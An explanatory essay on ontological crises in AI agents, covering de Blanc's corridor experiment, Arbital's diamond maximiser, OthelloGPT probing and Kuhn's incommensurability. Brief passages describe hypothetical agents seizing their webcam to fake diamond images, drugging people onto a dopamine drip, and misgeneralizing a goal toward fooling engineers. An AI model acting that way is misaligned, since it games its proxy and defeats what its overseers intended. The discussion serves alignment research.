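# Ontological crises restated as concept shift in learned representations

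## How a goal can depend on a model of the world

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one, and the agent's goal, which was defined in terms of the old model, has no clear meaning in the new one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) posed the problem for artificial agents whose programmers write the goal by hand. Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which acquire whatever goals they have in training. Researchers have since described several similar problems in trained networks, mostly in different terms. Comparing these problems with de Blanc's requires some terms from each, and the older terms are easier to start with.

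### Agents, utility functions and ontologies

An agent, in de Blanc's usage, is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. Its ontology is the set of states, objects and variables it uses to model the world. Philosophers use the word for the study of what exists, but an agent's ontology can be wrong about what exists, and usually is to some degree. The ontology of a simple chess program contains 64 squares, the pieces on them and whose turn it is, but not the table under the board or the room around the table.

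A utility function turns a goal into numbers. It assigns a number to every state in the ontology, with higher numbers for states that serve the goal better. To assess an action, the agent uses its model to work out how probable each state would be after that action, multiplies each state's utility by that probability, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(s)

The agent then takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility, EU. The goal depends on the model through *s*, because the sum runs over the model's states and U is defined only for those states. U is like a table with one row per state. If the agent adopts a new model with different states, the rows no longer match anything the agent predicts.

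A programmer can instead write the goal in terms of what the agent senses, since a camera delivers the same kind of signal whatever theory of the world the agent holds. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent with unlimited computing power, works this way and maximises the values that arrive in a reward channel. The entry *ontology identification* on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for AI safety research, explains what would go wrong if someone wanted AIXI to make diamonds instead. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its sense data and relies most on those that have predicted well. A programmer can interpret the output of such a program, because it is a forecast of the bits that the webcam will send. The program might simulate every nearby atom, but the programmer has no general method for finding the diamonds in that simulation. The only diamond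 goal that anyone could write for AIXI is therefore about pictures of diamonds, and an agent can achieve that by taking control of its webcam and showing it pictures. De Blanc rejected goals about sense data on similar grounds, arguing that a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the outside world that the agent's builders care about.

A goal about diamonds has to refer to something in the model that underlies the sense data. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a small example. The agent receives two true-or-false observations, and its utility depends on a variable in the environment that it cannot observe directly and has to infer. The designer cannot point to that variable in advance, because nobody knows yet what the agent's model will look like, so the designer writes a description of it instead. After a set number of time steps, the agent switches to its "mature"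 utility function, which applies to whatever in the learned model matches the description. The result depends heavily on whether exactly one thing matches.

### One giraffe or four

Sometimes four things in the new model match one in the old. Zoologists regarded giraffes as a single species for more than two centuries, as IFAW's *How new science is changing giraffe conservation* recounts. In 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) recognised four: the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes. IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)* attributes the change to a decade of new genetic, anatomical and geographic evidence.

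Suppose a conservationist wants to save the giraffe, and her utility function is the number of giraffes alive. This works well enough while giraffes are classified as one species. Good Morning America reported estimates for the four new species: fewer than 6,000 northern giraffes, about 16,000 reticulated, 45,400 Masai and 49,850 southern, or roughly 117,000 in all. A plan that added 10,000 southern giraffes but let every northern giraffe die would raise the total by more than 4,000. The plan succeeds by her old utility function, but it fails if saving the giraffe means that no giraffe species goes extinct.

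She could add the four populations together, or look only at the smallest, or weight them in some other way. With a single species the sum and the minimum are the same number, so nothing in her old goal favours one over the other. No further genetic study will tell her which she meant, either. The choice has practical weight: Michael Brown, who led the assessment, told reporters that the species differ in population size, threats and conservation needs, according to AP's *How many giraffe species are in Africa?*

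Real conservationists were better prepared than this one. The old classification already had nine subspecies, and people who care about giraffes have other reasons to guide them when a word in their goal turns out to cover four things. An artificial agent that has only its table of utilities has no other reasons to use. A better theory may also drop a term altogether, which is worse than splitting it because the agent then doesn't even have a shortlist of candidates to choose from.

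The 2025 decision changed only the zoologists' model of giraffes. The animals themselves were the same, in the same places and in the same numbers.

### Networks whose ontology nobody wrote

A programmer can read a hand-built agent's ontology and utility function in its source code. A neural network has neither written out in a form a programmer can read. It is a long chain of arithmetic, arranged in layers, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers give it examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and use an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the consequence: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

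*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, a small network trained only to predict which moves could legally come next in Othello. In this game, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid and flip the discs they enclose. The training data consisted of lists of moves such as "A4", with no rules and no mention of a board. Even so, over 99 percent of the moves it predicted were legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), and *Emergent World Representations* found evidence that the network achieved this partly by keeping track of a board.

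At each layer, OthelloGPT produces 512 numbers, called activations, for each move in the game. A representation is a pattern in a network's activations that encodes something about its input. To look for one, researchers use a probe, a small separate classifier that is trained to predict a property of the input from the activations. Here, that property is the state of each square on the board. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses only weighted sums of the activations. In the first experiments, linear probes did poorly and more complicated ones did well.

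*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why linear probes had never exceeded 75 percent accuracy. Earlier researchers had all trained their probes to classify squares as black, white or empty. When the probes were trained instead to classify squares as *mine*, *yours* or empty, relative to the player whose turn it was, accuracy rose above 99 percent in the later layers. A linear probe on an untrained network reached about 35 percent. The trained network had an ontology of sorts, but its categories differed from those its makers had assumed.

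A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. So Nanda and colleagues edited the activations to change a disc from *yours* to *mine* in the network's internal board, and checked whether its predictions followed the change. Scored against the moves legal on the altered board, the predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors without the edit and 0.1 with it. The internal board still doesn't fully explain how the network works. Late in the game, OthelloGPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which it completes the board, perhaps because a nearly full board allows shortcuts.

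This mismatch of categories was harmless because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate *mine* and *yours* into black and white without losing anything. The conservationist has no such rule for translating "the giraffe" into four species.

The edit was a simple addition, and two more terms describe it. A feature is a structure in a network's activations that corresponds to one concept. Its strength predicts whether the concept is present, and changing its strength changes the network's behaviour to match. Barez and colleagues give roughly this definition. Some researchers instead use "feature" to mean the concept itself or the pattern in the input, and statisticians use it to mean an input variable.

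If one treats the 512 numbers as coordinates, each set of activations is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular mixture of the 512 numbers. Many features seem to be directions. In that case the activations *h* for an input *x* are approximately a weighted sum,

h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is the strength of that feature for this input. Moving the point along a direction strengthens the feature. The best-known demonstration concerns Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic, in which researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount, the model's text drifted towards the bridge.

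Some features are not directions. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. Even when researchers find a direction that works, the network may also encode the same concept elsewhere in another form. Barez and colleagues add that a network may use concepts for which people have no words. A description of a trained network's ontology is therefore a partial reconstruction from experiments, whereas de Blanc's programmer could have printed the ontology out.

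### Goals that training leaves open

Training data can leave an agent's goal undetermined, just as it can its ontology. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct, using labels from human engineers that happen always to be right. Training might produce an agent that predicts whether the code is correct, or just as easily one that predicts what label the engineer would give. Both earn a perfect score, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ on code written to fool the engineer. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a network competently pursues the wrong one of two such goals in a new situation.

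The training distribution is the probability distribution from which a network's training examples are drawn. It determines which inputs appear, how often, and with what correct answers. Distribution shift occurs when the network is later given examples from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the simple example of a vision system that learns from daytime photographs and then has to work at night.

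Two quantities from information theory help in comparing distributions. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how uncertain an outcome is. It is one bit for a fair coin, about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and zero for a coin with two heads. Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), measures how poorly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P. If a coin is fair but someone believes it lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. If the belief were right, the divergence would be zero. Swapping P and Q changes the result, so if the coin lands heads nine times in ten but someone believes it is fair, the divergence is about 0.53 bits.

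De Blanc used Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare an agent's old ontology with its new one. Researchers who study trained networks also use it, for instance to compare a network's outputs before and after they edit its activations. But using the same measure is only weak evidence that they are studying the same problem. A camera system that fails at night has received new kinds of input, but its ontology may not have changed. In the giraffe example, the categories changed while the animals stayed the same. The agent that learned to predict the engineer's labels may have a stable model of the world and a goal that is clear in that model's terms, but is not the goal anyone wanted.

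Later work might also match de Blanc's problem only in part. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argued that what people had treated as a single problem was many problems, which differ in difficulty and call for different methods. If so, a later description might capture one of them well and miss the rest. Such descriptions could come from work on goal misgeneralization, on measured changes in a network's features, or on natural latents, which are hidden variables that different models of the same world might be expected to share. It is an open question whether de Blanc's problem remains the same problem when such work describes it in terms of trained networks.

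## The original problem and its five parts

The first agent in de Blanc's paper knows classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so a programmer can write the goal in terms of atoms. Suppose the agent then learns quantum physics. Quantum theory does not treat atoms as basic, or even as clearly separate objects, and a model built on it may not mention them. The agent's utility function still ranks motions of atoms, while its predictions are now about something else. (Temperature itself may survive the change of theory, which is why it comes up again in work on natural latents.)

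A goal about sense data, such as a thermometer's reading, would avoid this problem, because the possible readings stay the same whatever theory the agent holds. De Blanc grants that humans and other animals rely partly on something similar, but he rejects such goals because the reading, like the webcam's pictures of diamonds, is only a proxy for what the builders want. A goal about the room itself requires a model of the room, and that model may turn out to be wrong.

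### Two models and a map

Quantum physics is too large for a first attempt at a solution, so de Blanc worked with finite state models. Such a model has a fixed number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state then determines the probability of each sensor reading. For each action *x*, each column of the transition matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of the next state given one current state. Each column of the output matrix A lists the probabilities of the sensor readings given one state.

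The agent starts with an old model, O₀, and a utility function U over that model's states. It comes to believe that a new model, O₁, is more accurate. Both models have the same actions and possible sensor readings, which de Blanc treats as fixed features of the agent's body.

His method is to find a map φ from the states of O₁ to the states of O₀. To evaluate a state of the new model, the agent uses φ to find the corresponding old state and takes that state's utility. The new utility function is U∘φ, meaning "φ first, then U". The map φ can also be probabilistic. If it sends a new state to an old state of utility 10 with probability 0.7 and to one of utility 0 with probability 0.3, the new state has a utility of 7.

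De Blanc sets three conditions on φ:

- It depends only on the structure of the two models, and not on what anyone has named their states.
- If the models are isomorphic, meaning that their states pair off one to one with every probability preserved, φ is that pairing.
- If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ is nearly such a pairing.

He concedes that nobody needs to replace a model with an isomorphic one, but the near-isomorphic case matters more. The old and new models describe the same reality, so he expects both to resemble it, and therefore each other.

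That expectation is least likely to hold in the cases that would cause the worst crises. *Ontological Breakthroughs and Individuation of Phenomena in the Natural and Human Sciences* (McAllister, 2026) describes the replacement of one theory by another with a radically different ontology as a characteristic form of progress in the natural sciences. Two such theories can predict many of the same observations without having similar structures.

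To turn the conditions into a calculation, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which doesn't have to be a true inverse of φ. He then borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science: it should be possible to use either model to simulate the other. That gives four approximate equations:

φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, for every action *x*

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

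The products are read from right to left. In φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, φ converts a new state into old ones, T₀ˣ predicts the effect of action *x* under the old model, and φ⁻¹ converts the prediction back into new states. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The equations with A mean that a state and its translation should produce the same sensor readings.

De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, column by column, and looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that make the total as small as possible:

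Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

The sensor terms here follow his prose, not his printed formula, which has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in their place. The matrices in those products have the wrong sizes to multiply.

In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, which gives different answers depending on which distribution counts as the true one. De Blanc always treats the models' own matrices as the true distributions and the translations as the approximations. The total covers both directions, so it stays the same if the old and new models are swapped. But he gives no reason for preferring this measure to others, and another measure might favour a different φ, which would give the agent a different goal.

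### A corridor with one cell too few

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. At each step it moves left or right, and if it tries to move past an end it stays where it is. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

Most people would say the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that it might conceivably stop one cell short, since the corridor is longer than it had thought.

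No φ can make the two corridors match exactly, because crossing the old one takes three moves and crossing the new one takes four. De Blanc's program therefore used hill climbing to find the closest match it could. It started with random values for φ and φ⁻¹ and kept adjusting them to reduce the total. Such a search can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. The program found several such solutions, and de Blanc published the best result from ten runs. The table shows his φ and its effect on two goals, his own and a less convenient one.

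| Cell in the new corridor | Matching cell in the old corridor | Utility if the goal was "right end" | Utility if the goal was "second cell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end of one corridor clearly matches the right end of the other, largely because the sensor gives the "right end" reading in only one cell of each. The inner cells all give the same reading, so they can be matched only by how many moves they are from the ends.

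Those distances conflict for the second cell. In the old four-cell corridor, it was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, cell 2 is one step from the left end, but cell 3 is two steps from the right end. The published φ gives full credit for cell 2 and about half credit for cell 3. Measuring the corridor will never show the agent which of the two descriptions its goal was about, because both described the same cell in the old corridor.

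The half credit would change what the agent does. The agent can't stand still in an inner cell, so the best it could do in the old corridor was to step out of the second cell and back, in either direction. In the new corridor, a step to the right earns 0.503 and a step to the left earns nothing. If the agent adds up utility over time, it will shuttle between cells 2 and 3, although its original utility function didn't favor cell 3 over cell 1. An observer might not notice the change, because the agent still spends half its time in cell 2. Stuart Armstrong's 2011 ranking of ontological crises by danger, reproduced in the Tartu thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, treats hidden distortion as more dangerous than open breakdown. The worst result he lists is a utility function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change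 hard to detect.

De Blanc remarks that converting a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. In his numbers, this holds for the end cells but not for the middle of the new corridor. An agent that starts in cell 3 returns there with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to land in either cell 2 (0.360) or cell 4 (0.355). (In his matrix for the opposite round trip, one entry is given as 0.137, but the multiplication gives 0.001.) Predictions made through the old model also lose accuracy. An agent that moves right from cell 3 is certain to arrive in cell 4, but the prediction made through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end about 0.50, an error of roughly 1.5 bits.

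Thomas Colthurst (2013) had two quibbles with the method, one small and one big. The small one was that φ shouldn't need to be constructed, because evidence strong enough to make a scientist change ontologies usually shows how the two are related. Special relativity, for example, put an upper limit on relative velocities but also specified how to combine velocities under the new rules. The corridor example suggests he is right. Suppose the agent found the fifth cell behind a false wall at the right end. The first four cells would then be the ones it always knew, and the old right end would be cell 4. De Blanc's φ doesn't use that history, because it depends only on the structure of the two models. Even with the history, we couldn't tell whether the agent had wanted to be in that particular cell or at the end, wherever the end was.

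The main quibble was with U∘φ itself. Colthurst imagines a line with positions 0 to 9, where higher is better, and a new model that divides the same line into positions 0 to 99. If φ groups the new positions in tens, the translated utility rises in steps. An agent that wants to reach the far end gains nothing by walking from 10 to 19, then gains a whole unit at 20. A smooth slope would make more sense. A reader replied that φ gives probabilities, so the translated values can change gradually. In the corridor they do, falling from 1 to 0.503 to 0. But that slope depends on how well the two models fit together, and it would be the same whatever the agent cared about.

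Colthurst proposed choosing among the utility functions that agree with the old one on average, using a prior that might favour smooth, symmetrical or simple functions. He called the content of this prior "meta-preferences", and did not think mathematics could supply all of it. Suppose a robot is cautious about gambling with a resource X and then discovers a new resource Y. Colthurst said that nothing settles in advance how cautious the robot should be with Y, and that designers who ignore the question may get a robot that behaves unexpectedly.

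Another reader in the forum discussion thought the choice of ontology raised so many hard philosophical questions that looking for algorithms was at best premature. De Blanc called his own algorithm ad hoc, said it was too slow for large ontologies, and hoped it would open the subject to other people.

### An agent that makes diamonds

The second standard example is on Arbital, a site that Eliezer Yudkowsky started for discussions of AI safety. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately simple. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so specifying the goal doesn't require a definition of happiness or justice. The agent also has unlimited computing power, so a lack of it can't explain any failure.

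A designer could still fail in two ways. First, the designer might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon atom's nucleus has six protons, and protons are made of quarks, but there may be something more basic than quarks that physicists have not found. Second, the designer might not know where the agent's model represents diamonds, a problem familiar from AIXI.

Arbital's agent is AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI with a model that anyone can read. The agent considers only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists pictured them before they knew about nuclei. In its code, carbon is type 6, and each atom has a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms that are bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. Every hypothesis uses this format, so the agent can count these atoms in any future it considers. It updates the probabilities of its hypotheses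 as sense data arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected count.

The real universe does not consist of classical atoms, and eventually the agent will observe a quantum experiment. None of its hypotheses has quantum fields as basic ingredients, so it has to explain the result with atoms. According to Arbital, the simplest available explanation is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent will then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, though Arbital does not claim to predict what the agent would actually do.

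An agent could also admit that quarks exist and behave in the same way. Suppose it gives universes made of quarks a total probability *p*, and its utility function, which finds no type-6 atoms in them, gives them all the same value *c*. Then

EU(a) = p·c + (1 − p)·EU_atoms(a)

where the last factor is the expected utility of action *a* if the universe consists of classical atoms. No action changes what the universe consists of, so p·c is the same for every action and can't affect which one comes out best. Even if *p* is 0.999999, the agent's choices depend entirely on the remaining one chance in a million. In this sense it cares only about worlds that it considers very improbable.

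AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, because its prior and utility function share one ontology, which it can never abandon. New evidence may leave it more and more confused, or, if its hypotheses are rich enough, it may build a bizarre model of the evidence in the old terms. Its utility function stays well defined but loses its connection to what the designers meant by it. De Blanc's agent does move to a new model, where its utility function has no values until something supplies them. The two failures may look similar to someone watching the agent, but they need different remedies. AIXI-atomic needs a wider range of hypotheses, which would then give it the problem that de Blanc's agent already has.

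Intuitively, when the diamond maker learns nuclear physics, it should decide that carbon atoms were always nuclei with six protons, and count those. Arbital calls this utility rebinding, meaning that the goal's terms get new referents after the ontology changes. The article says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's φ is not one, because it matches complete states of small models, whereas a diamond is one object among many within a state. He listed larger, structured ontologies among the cases his method did not yet handle.

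An agent will probably need rebinding before any revolution in physics. According to Arbital, a realistic agent would not model everything atom by atom. It would model wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry, and would keep looking for more efficient ways to represent both. Suppose it finds that it can store a diamond as one repeating pattern plus a list of flaws. Its model then no longer contains the lists of neighbours that its utility function checks, although its physics is unchanged. Arbital predicts that an agent will make discoveries of this kind long before it learns anything new about what matter is made of.

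### Whether carbon-14 counts

Rebinding is harder because carbon nuclei are not all the same. Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, but two more neutrons. It forms the same bonds but weighs more. Before the agent knew about neutrons, its goal didn't distinguish between the two. Now it has to decide whether a carbon-14 diamond is worth as much as any other diamond, and learning more about carbon-14 won't help, because it already knows every relevant fact.

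Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to caring about whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to care about a creature that has many of those parts but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Knowing the chimpanzee's anatomy doesn't settle how much it matters. But anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions makes that decision anyway, perhaps without noticing.

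The article suggests separating these cases from the rest of the problem. A formal method might rebind the goal to at least ordinary carbon-12 and identify the doubtful cases so that the agent can ask its programmers about them. According to Arbital, asking is better than averaging over the possible meanings as though the agent were unsure which was true. De Blanc's φ does average, so although an agent in cell 3 of the long corridor knows exactly where it is, φ gives that cell a value as if there were an even chance that it was the old second cell.

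Asking the programmers has its own difficulty, because "programmer" is also a term in the agent's ontology. If the agent believes that programmers consist of classical atoms and then learns that nothing does, it may no longer know whom to ask. An unsigned commenter on the Arbital page disputes this, arguing that the agent can relearn what a programmer is under its new physics by whatever method it used the first time, and that its idea of a programmer will more likely change along with its physics. In the same thread, the commenter calls the whole problem an artifact of the diamond example, which tempts people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter says everyone agrees that this won't work for a real system, but concedes that there is some real problem about getting agents to care about things in the world.

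This is a good objection to hand-written definitions, but an agent that learned "carbon" from examples might well still recognise ordinary carbon after its model of physics changed. However, if the examples didn't distinguish carbon-14 from other carbon, they don't determine whether the goal includes carbon-14.

Most published examples are easier than this. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) notes that it is usually fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve them, and gives one example that its author did not know how to resolve. The right end of the corridor and ordinary carbon are both easy cases. A method that succeeds on easy cases may only reproduce what everyone already thought.

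### One problem or several

Rao Pärnpuu's Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, divides the problem into several smaller ones. The largest group concerns granularity, where the new model describes the same things in more or less detail. Sometimes a bridge law, a statement linking a term in one theory to a term in the other, connects the two levels. Pärnpuu's example is the molecular theory of heat, which an agent can use to translate its goal. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent could do this easily if it had to learn only that theory, but Pärnpuu expects a move to quantum theory to take more than a bridge law.

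In other cases one old term has many counterparts. A human and a chimpanzee can both be in pain while their brains are in different states, and different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes. Philosophers call the hardest cases incommensurable. Newton's and Einstein's theories both describe the motions of the planets well, but "mass" means something different in each. More observations of the planets won't help an agent translate a goal about Newtonian mass, because the two theories can draw on the same observations.

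A second group concerns context. Pärnpuu rebuilds the corridor as a grid of four rows, with the agent confined to the second row, and then adds a fifth cell to the top row. The agent can't reach the new far right of the world, so it is unclear what its goal requires. He also imagines an agent that promotes economic growth in a city and then learns astronomy. On the scale of the universe, driving one person to work achieves almost nothing. This agent should ignore what it has learned, but a language program that discovers punctuation should take it into account, because commas and question marks change what sentences mean. Pärnpuu's test is whether the change serves the system's intended purpose.

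His last group contains special cases. One is the goal of finding a sister who turns out not to exist. Another is an agent that is told to make people happy and puts them all on a dopamine drip.

Pärnpuu leaves open whether a general solution is possible, and argues that researchers should begin with the easier cases. That is reasonable advice, but his cases cover more than de Blanc's problem. The dopamine drip needs no change of ontology, since the agent could do it with its original model. In some of the context cases, as Pärnpuu says in the thesis, the categories in the goal don't have to change either, and the agent has simply encountered a larger world. The cases closest to what de Blanc described are the granularity cases and the missing sister, whose absence leaves the goal with nothing to refer to.

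### The five parts

Several of these cases are near misses, in which an agent gets into trouble or learns something new but does not have de Blanc's problem, because a necessary condition is missing.

1. The goal is defined over the old model. AIXI, with its goal about a reward signal, can change its theory of the world as often as it likes and its goal will still be well defined.

2. A better model replaces the old one. AIXI-atomic never replaces its model, and so its goal goes wrong without ever becoming undefined.

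3. Some term in the goal has no counterpart in the new model, or has more than one. The right end of the corridor has exactly one, so the agent learns something important about the corridor and its goal survives. The second cell has two, and the missing sister has none.

4. Evidence does not fix the rule for carrying the goal over. Where a bridge law exists, as with heat, or where a discovery shows how the old terms relate to the new ones, as Colthurst expected it usually would, the agent has a translation to make but no crisis. In the corridor, evidence can't show whether "second cell" meant one step from the left or two steps from the right.

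5. Borderline cases call for a value judgment. If nobody cared which inner cell the agent stood in, a coin toss could settle the corridor. Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon matters to an agent that wants diamonds, and whether a chimpanzee counts as a person matters a great deal more.

The first three parts are explicit in de Blanc's paper, and the fourth is why he needed a procedure. The fifth comes mainly from Arbital and from Colthurst's meta-preferences. De Blanc's approach leaves little room for it, because a map that depends only on the structure of two models will be the same whether or not the agent values carbon-14. A crisis also doesn't have to include the fifth part. If all carbon were carbon-12, the diamond maker would still need a way to map atoms to nuclei, but it would not have to decide which isotopes it wanted.

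## Four tests of a faithful restatement

Restating de Blanc's problem for trained networks means replacing most of its vocabulary with terms for activations, training data or other things researchers can find in a network. Scientists have often carried old questions into new theories this way, and philosophers have studied what is lost when they do. The philosophers' work and an idea from computer science suggest four tests.

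### A question that physicists stopped asking

Descartes's followers believed one body could move another only by contact, so they expected a theory of gravity to explain what connects the Sun to a planet. Newton gave a law for the strength of the attraction but did not explain its cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, many scientists at first rejected his theory for this reason. They later accepted it and came to regard the question of gravity's cause as illegitimate. The question returned to physics only when general relativity answered it.

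This is a case of Kuhn loss, in which a new approach cannot state or solve a problem that its predecessor could. Thomas Kuhn described such losses in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Patton's *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again* uses the term more broadly, for any standard belief that scientists discard when they adopt a new framework.

Newton's physics was a great improvement, and its success made the loss easy to overlook. Patton quotes Kuhn on why scientists can't settle such disputes by counting the problems each side has solved, because the two sides don't agree on which problems need solving. A new framing of ontological crises could likewise lead to many good experiments on networks without addressing what an agent should do about carbon-14.

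### Learning a language without translating it

In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalled his claim that when words such as "force" and "mass" change their meanings along with a theory, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Critics wondered how he could then explain old theories in modern language. His answer, which Melogno (2020) describes as a reply to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam, was that translating a theory and interpreting it are different activities. A historian can learn the old language from examples of its use, much as a child learns a first language, and so know what the old sentences meant without having a modern equivalent for each one.

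Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* gives the example of Aristotle's word for motion. Modern readers take it to mean a change of position, which makes some passages of his physics look like nonsense. Aristotle used the word for every change with two end points, including growth. Newton's "force", "mass" and "weight" present a related difficulty. Students have to learn them together, because the laws and examples that explain each word also use the others.

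A translator who insists on a single modern sentence must choose which aspects of the original to preserve. Kuhn thought responsible translators could choose differently without any of them being simply wrong. The conservationist who discovers that "the giraffe" is four species faces much the same choice.

Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traces Kuhn's retreat from claiming that whole frameworks are incommensurable to claiming this only of small clusters of interdependent terms. McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's claim was local from the start. On either reading, most of the vocabulary carries over. In de Blanc's problem, the interdependent terms are probably "ontology", "goal" and "counterpart". If a researcher decides that a network's ontology is its set of features, then a counterpart has to be a relation between features, and the goal has to depend on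 features. A glossary that translates these terms one at a time could get each entry roughly right and still fail to preserve the problem.

*Incommensurability*, an overview of the debate, argues that people can compare theories through the things both refer to, even when they can't translate one theory into the other. Ptolemy counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, and Copernicus did the opposite. Both used the word "planet", but listing the objects each applied it to shows the change in meaning. Two versions of a problem can likewise be compared by listing the cases that belong to each.

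### One word for two masses

Sometimes an old term has two good candidates for its referent. Physicists after Einstein could distinguish a body's rest mass, *m*, from its relativistic mass, which grows with speed:

m_rel = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. For an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, the two masses differ by about one part in three trillion. At 60 percent of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 25 percent larger.

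Newtonians believed that a body's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true of rest mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. This makes it unclear which quantity they meant by "mass". Kuhn, in a passage that Sankey quotes, denied that Einstein's concepts have the same physical referents as Newton's. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact of the matter about which quantity the Newtonians meant. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view as saying that their word partially referred to both, which Field called partial denotation. On his account, a sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on every candidate reading, false if it is false on every one, and neither true nor false otherwise.

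Field's rule extends naturally to goals, though he was not writing about agents. Suppose an agent wants as much mass as possible in a storage ring and can either add 10 percent more matter at low speed or accelerate the matter already there to 60 percent of the speed of light. If it adds up the particles' rest masses, the first plan scores 1.10 and the second 1.00. If it adds up their relativistic masses, the first still scores 1.10 but the second scores 1.25. The old goal therefore doesn't determine which plan is better, but it does rank adding matter above doing nothing, because adding matter scores higher under both definitions of mass. So a goal with two candidate meanings can still settle many questions, and we can state the limits of what it leaves undetermined.

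Rivat's *How theoretical terms effectively refer* proposes judging whether a term refers by whether someone can specify its referent within the range where the theory is accurate. At the low speeds where Newton's theory is accurate, the two masses are too close for anyone to tell which one the word referred to. The agent plans to accelerate matter beyond those speeds.

Later usage doesn't help either. Vargas (2009) observes in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"* that physicists seem to have given up relativistic mass in favour of rest mass, but this doesn't show that an agent's builders, writing in Newton's terms, wanted rest mass all along.

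### What stays the same when the theory changes

McAllister is more optimistic about reference, at least in the natural sciences. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current deflects a magnetic needle. André-Marie Ampère explained the effect by a law of force, Michael Faraday explained it by fields in the 1840s, and physicists fit it fully into classical electrodynamics only in the 1880s. Throughout, anyone could repeat the experiment and see the needle move. In McAllister's view, scientists can replace their basic categories without losing their subject when they can find the phenomenon again by observation and experiment, without relying on the theory that explains it.

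He thinks phenomena constituted by meanings are different. Washing is a purification ritual only within a practice that gives it that significance, and a description of moving hands and water doesn't distinguish the ritual from ordinary washing. He argues that researchers who try to replace the meanings with something more basic either end up studying a different object or bring the old categories back in. One of his examples is behaviourism, which John B. Watson proposed in 1913 as a psychology without mental states. Psychologists later reintroduced beliefs and intentions.

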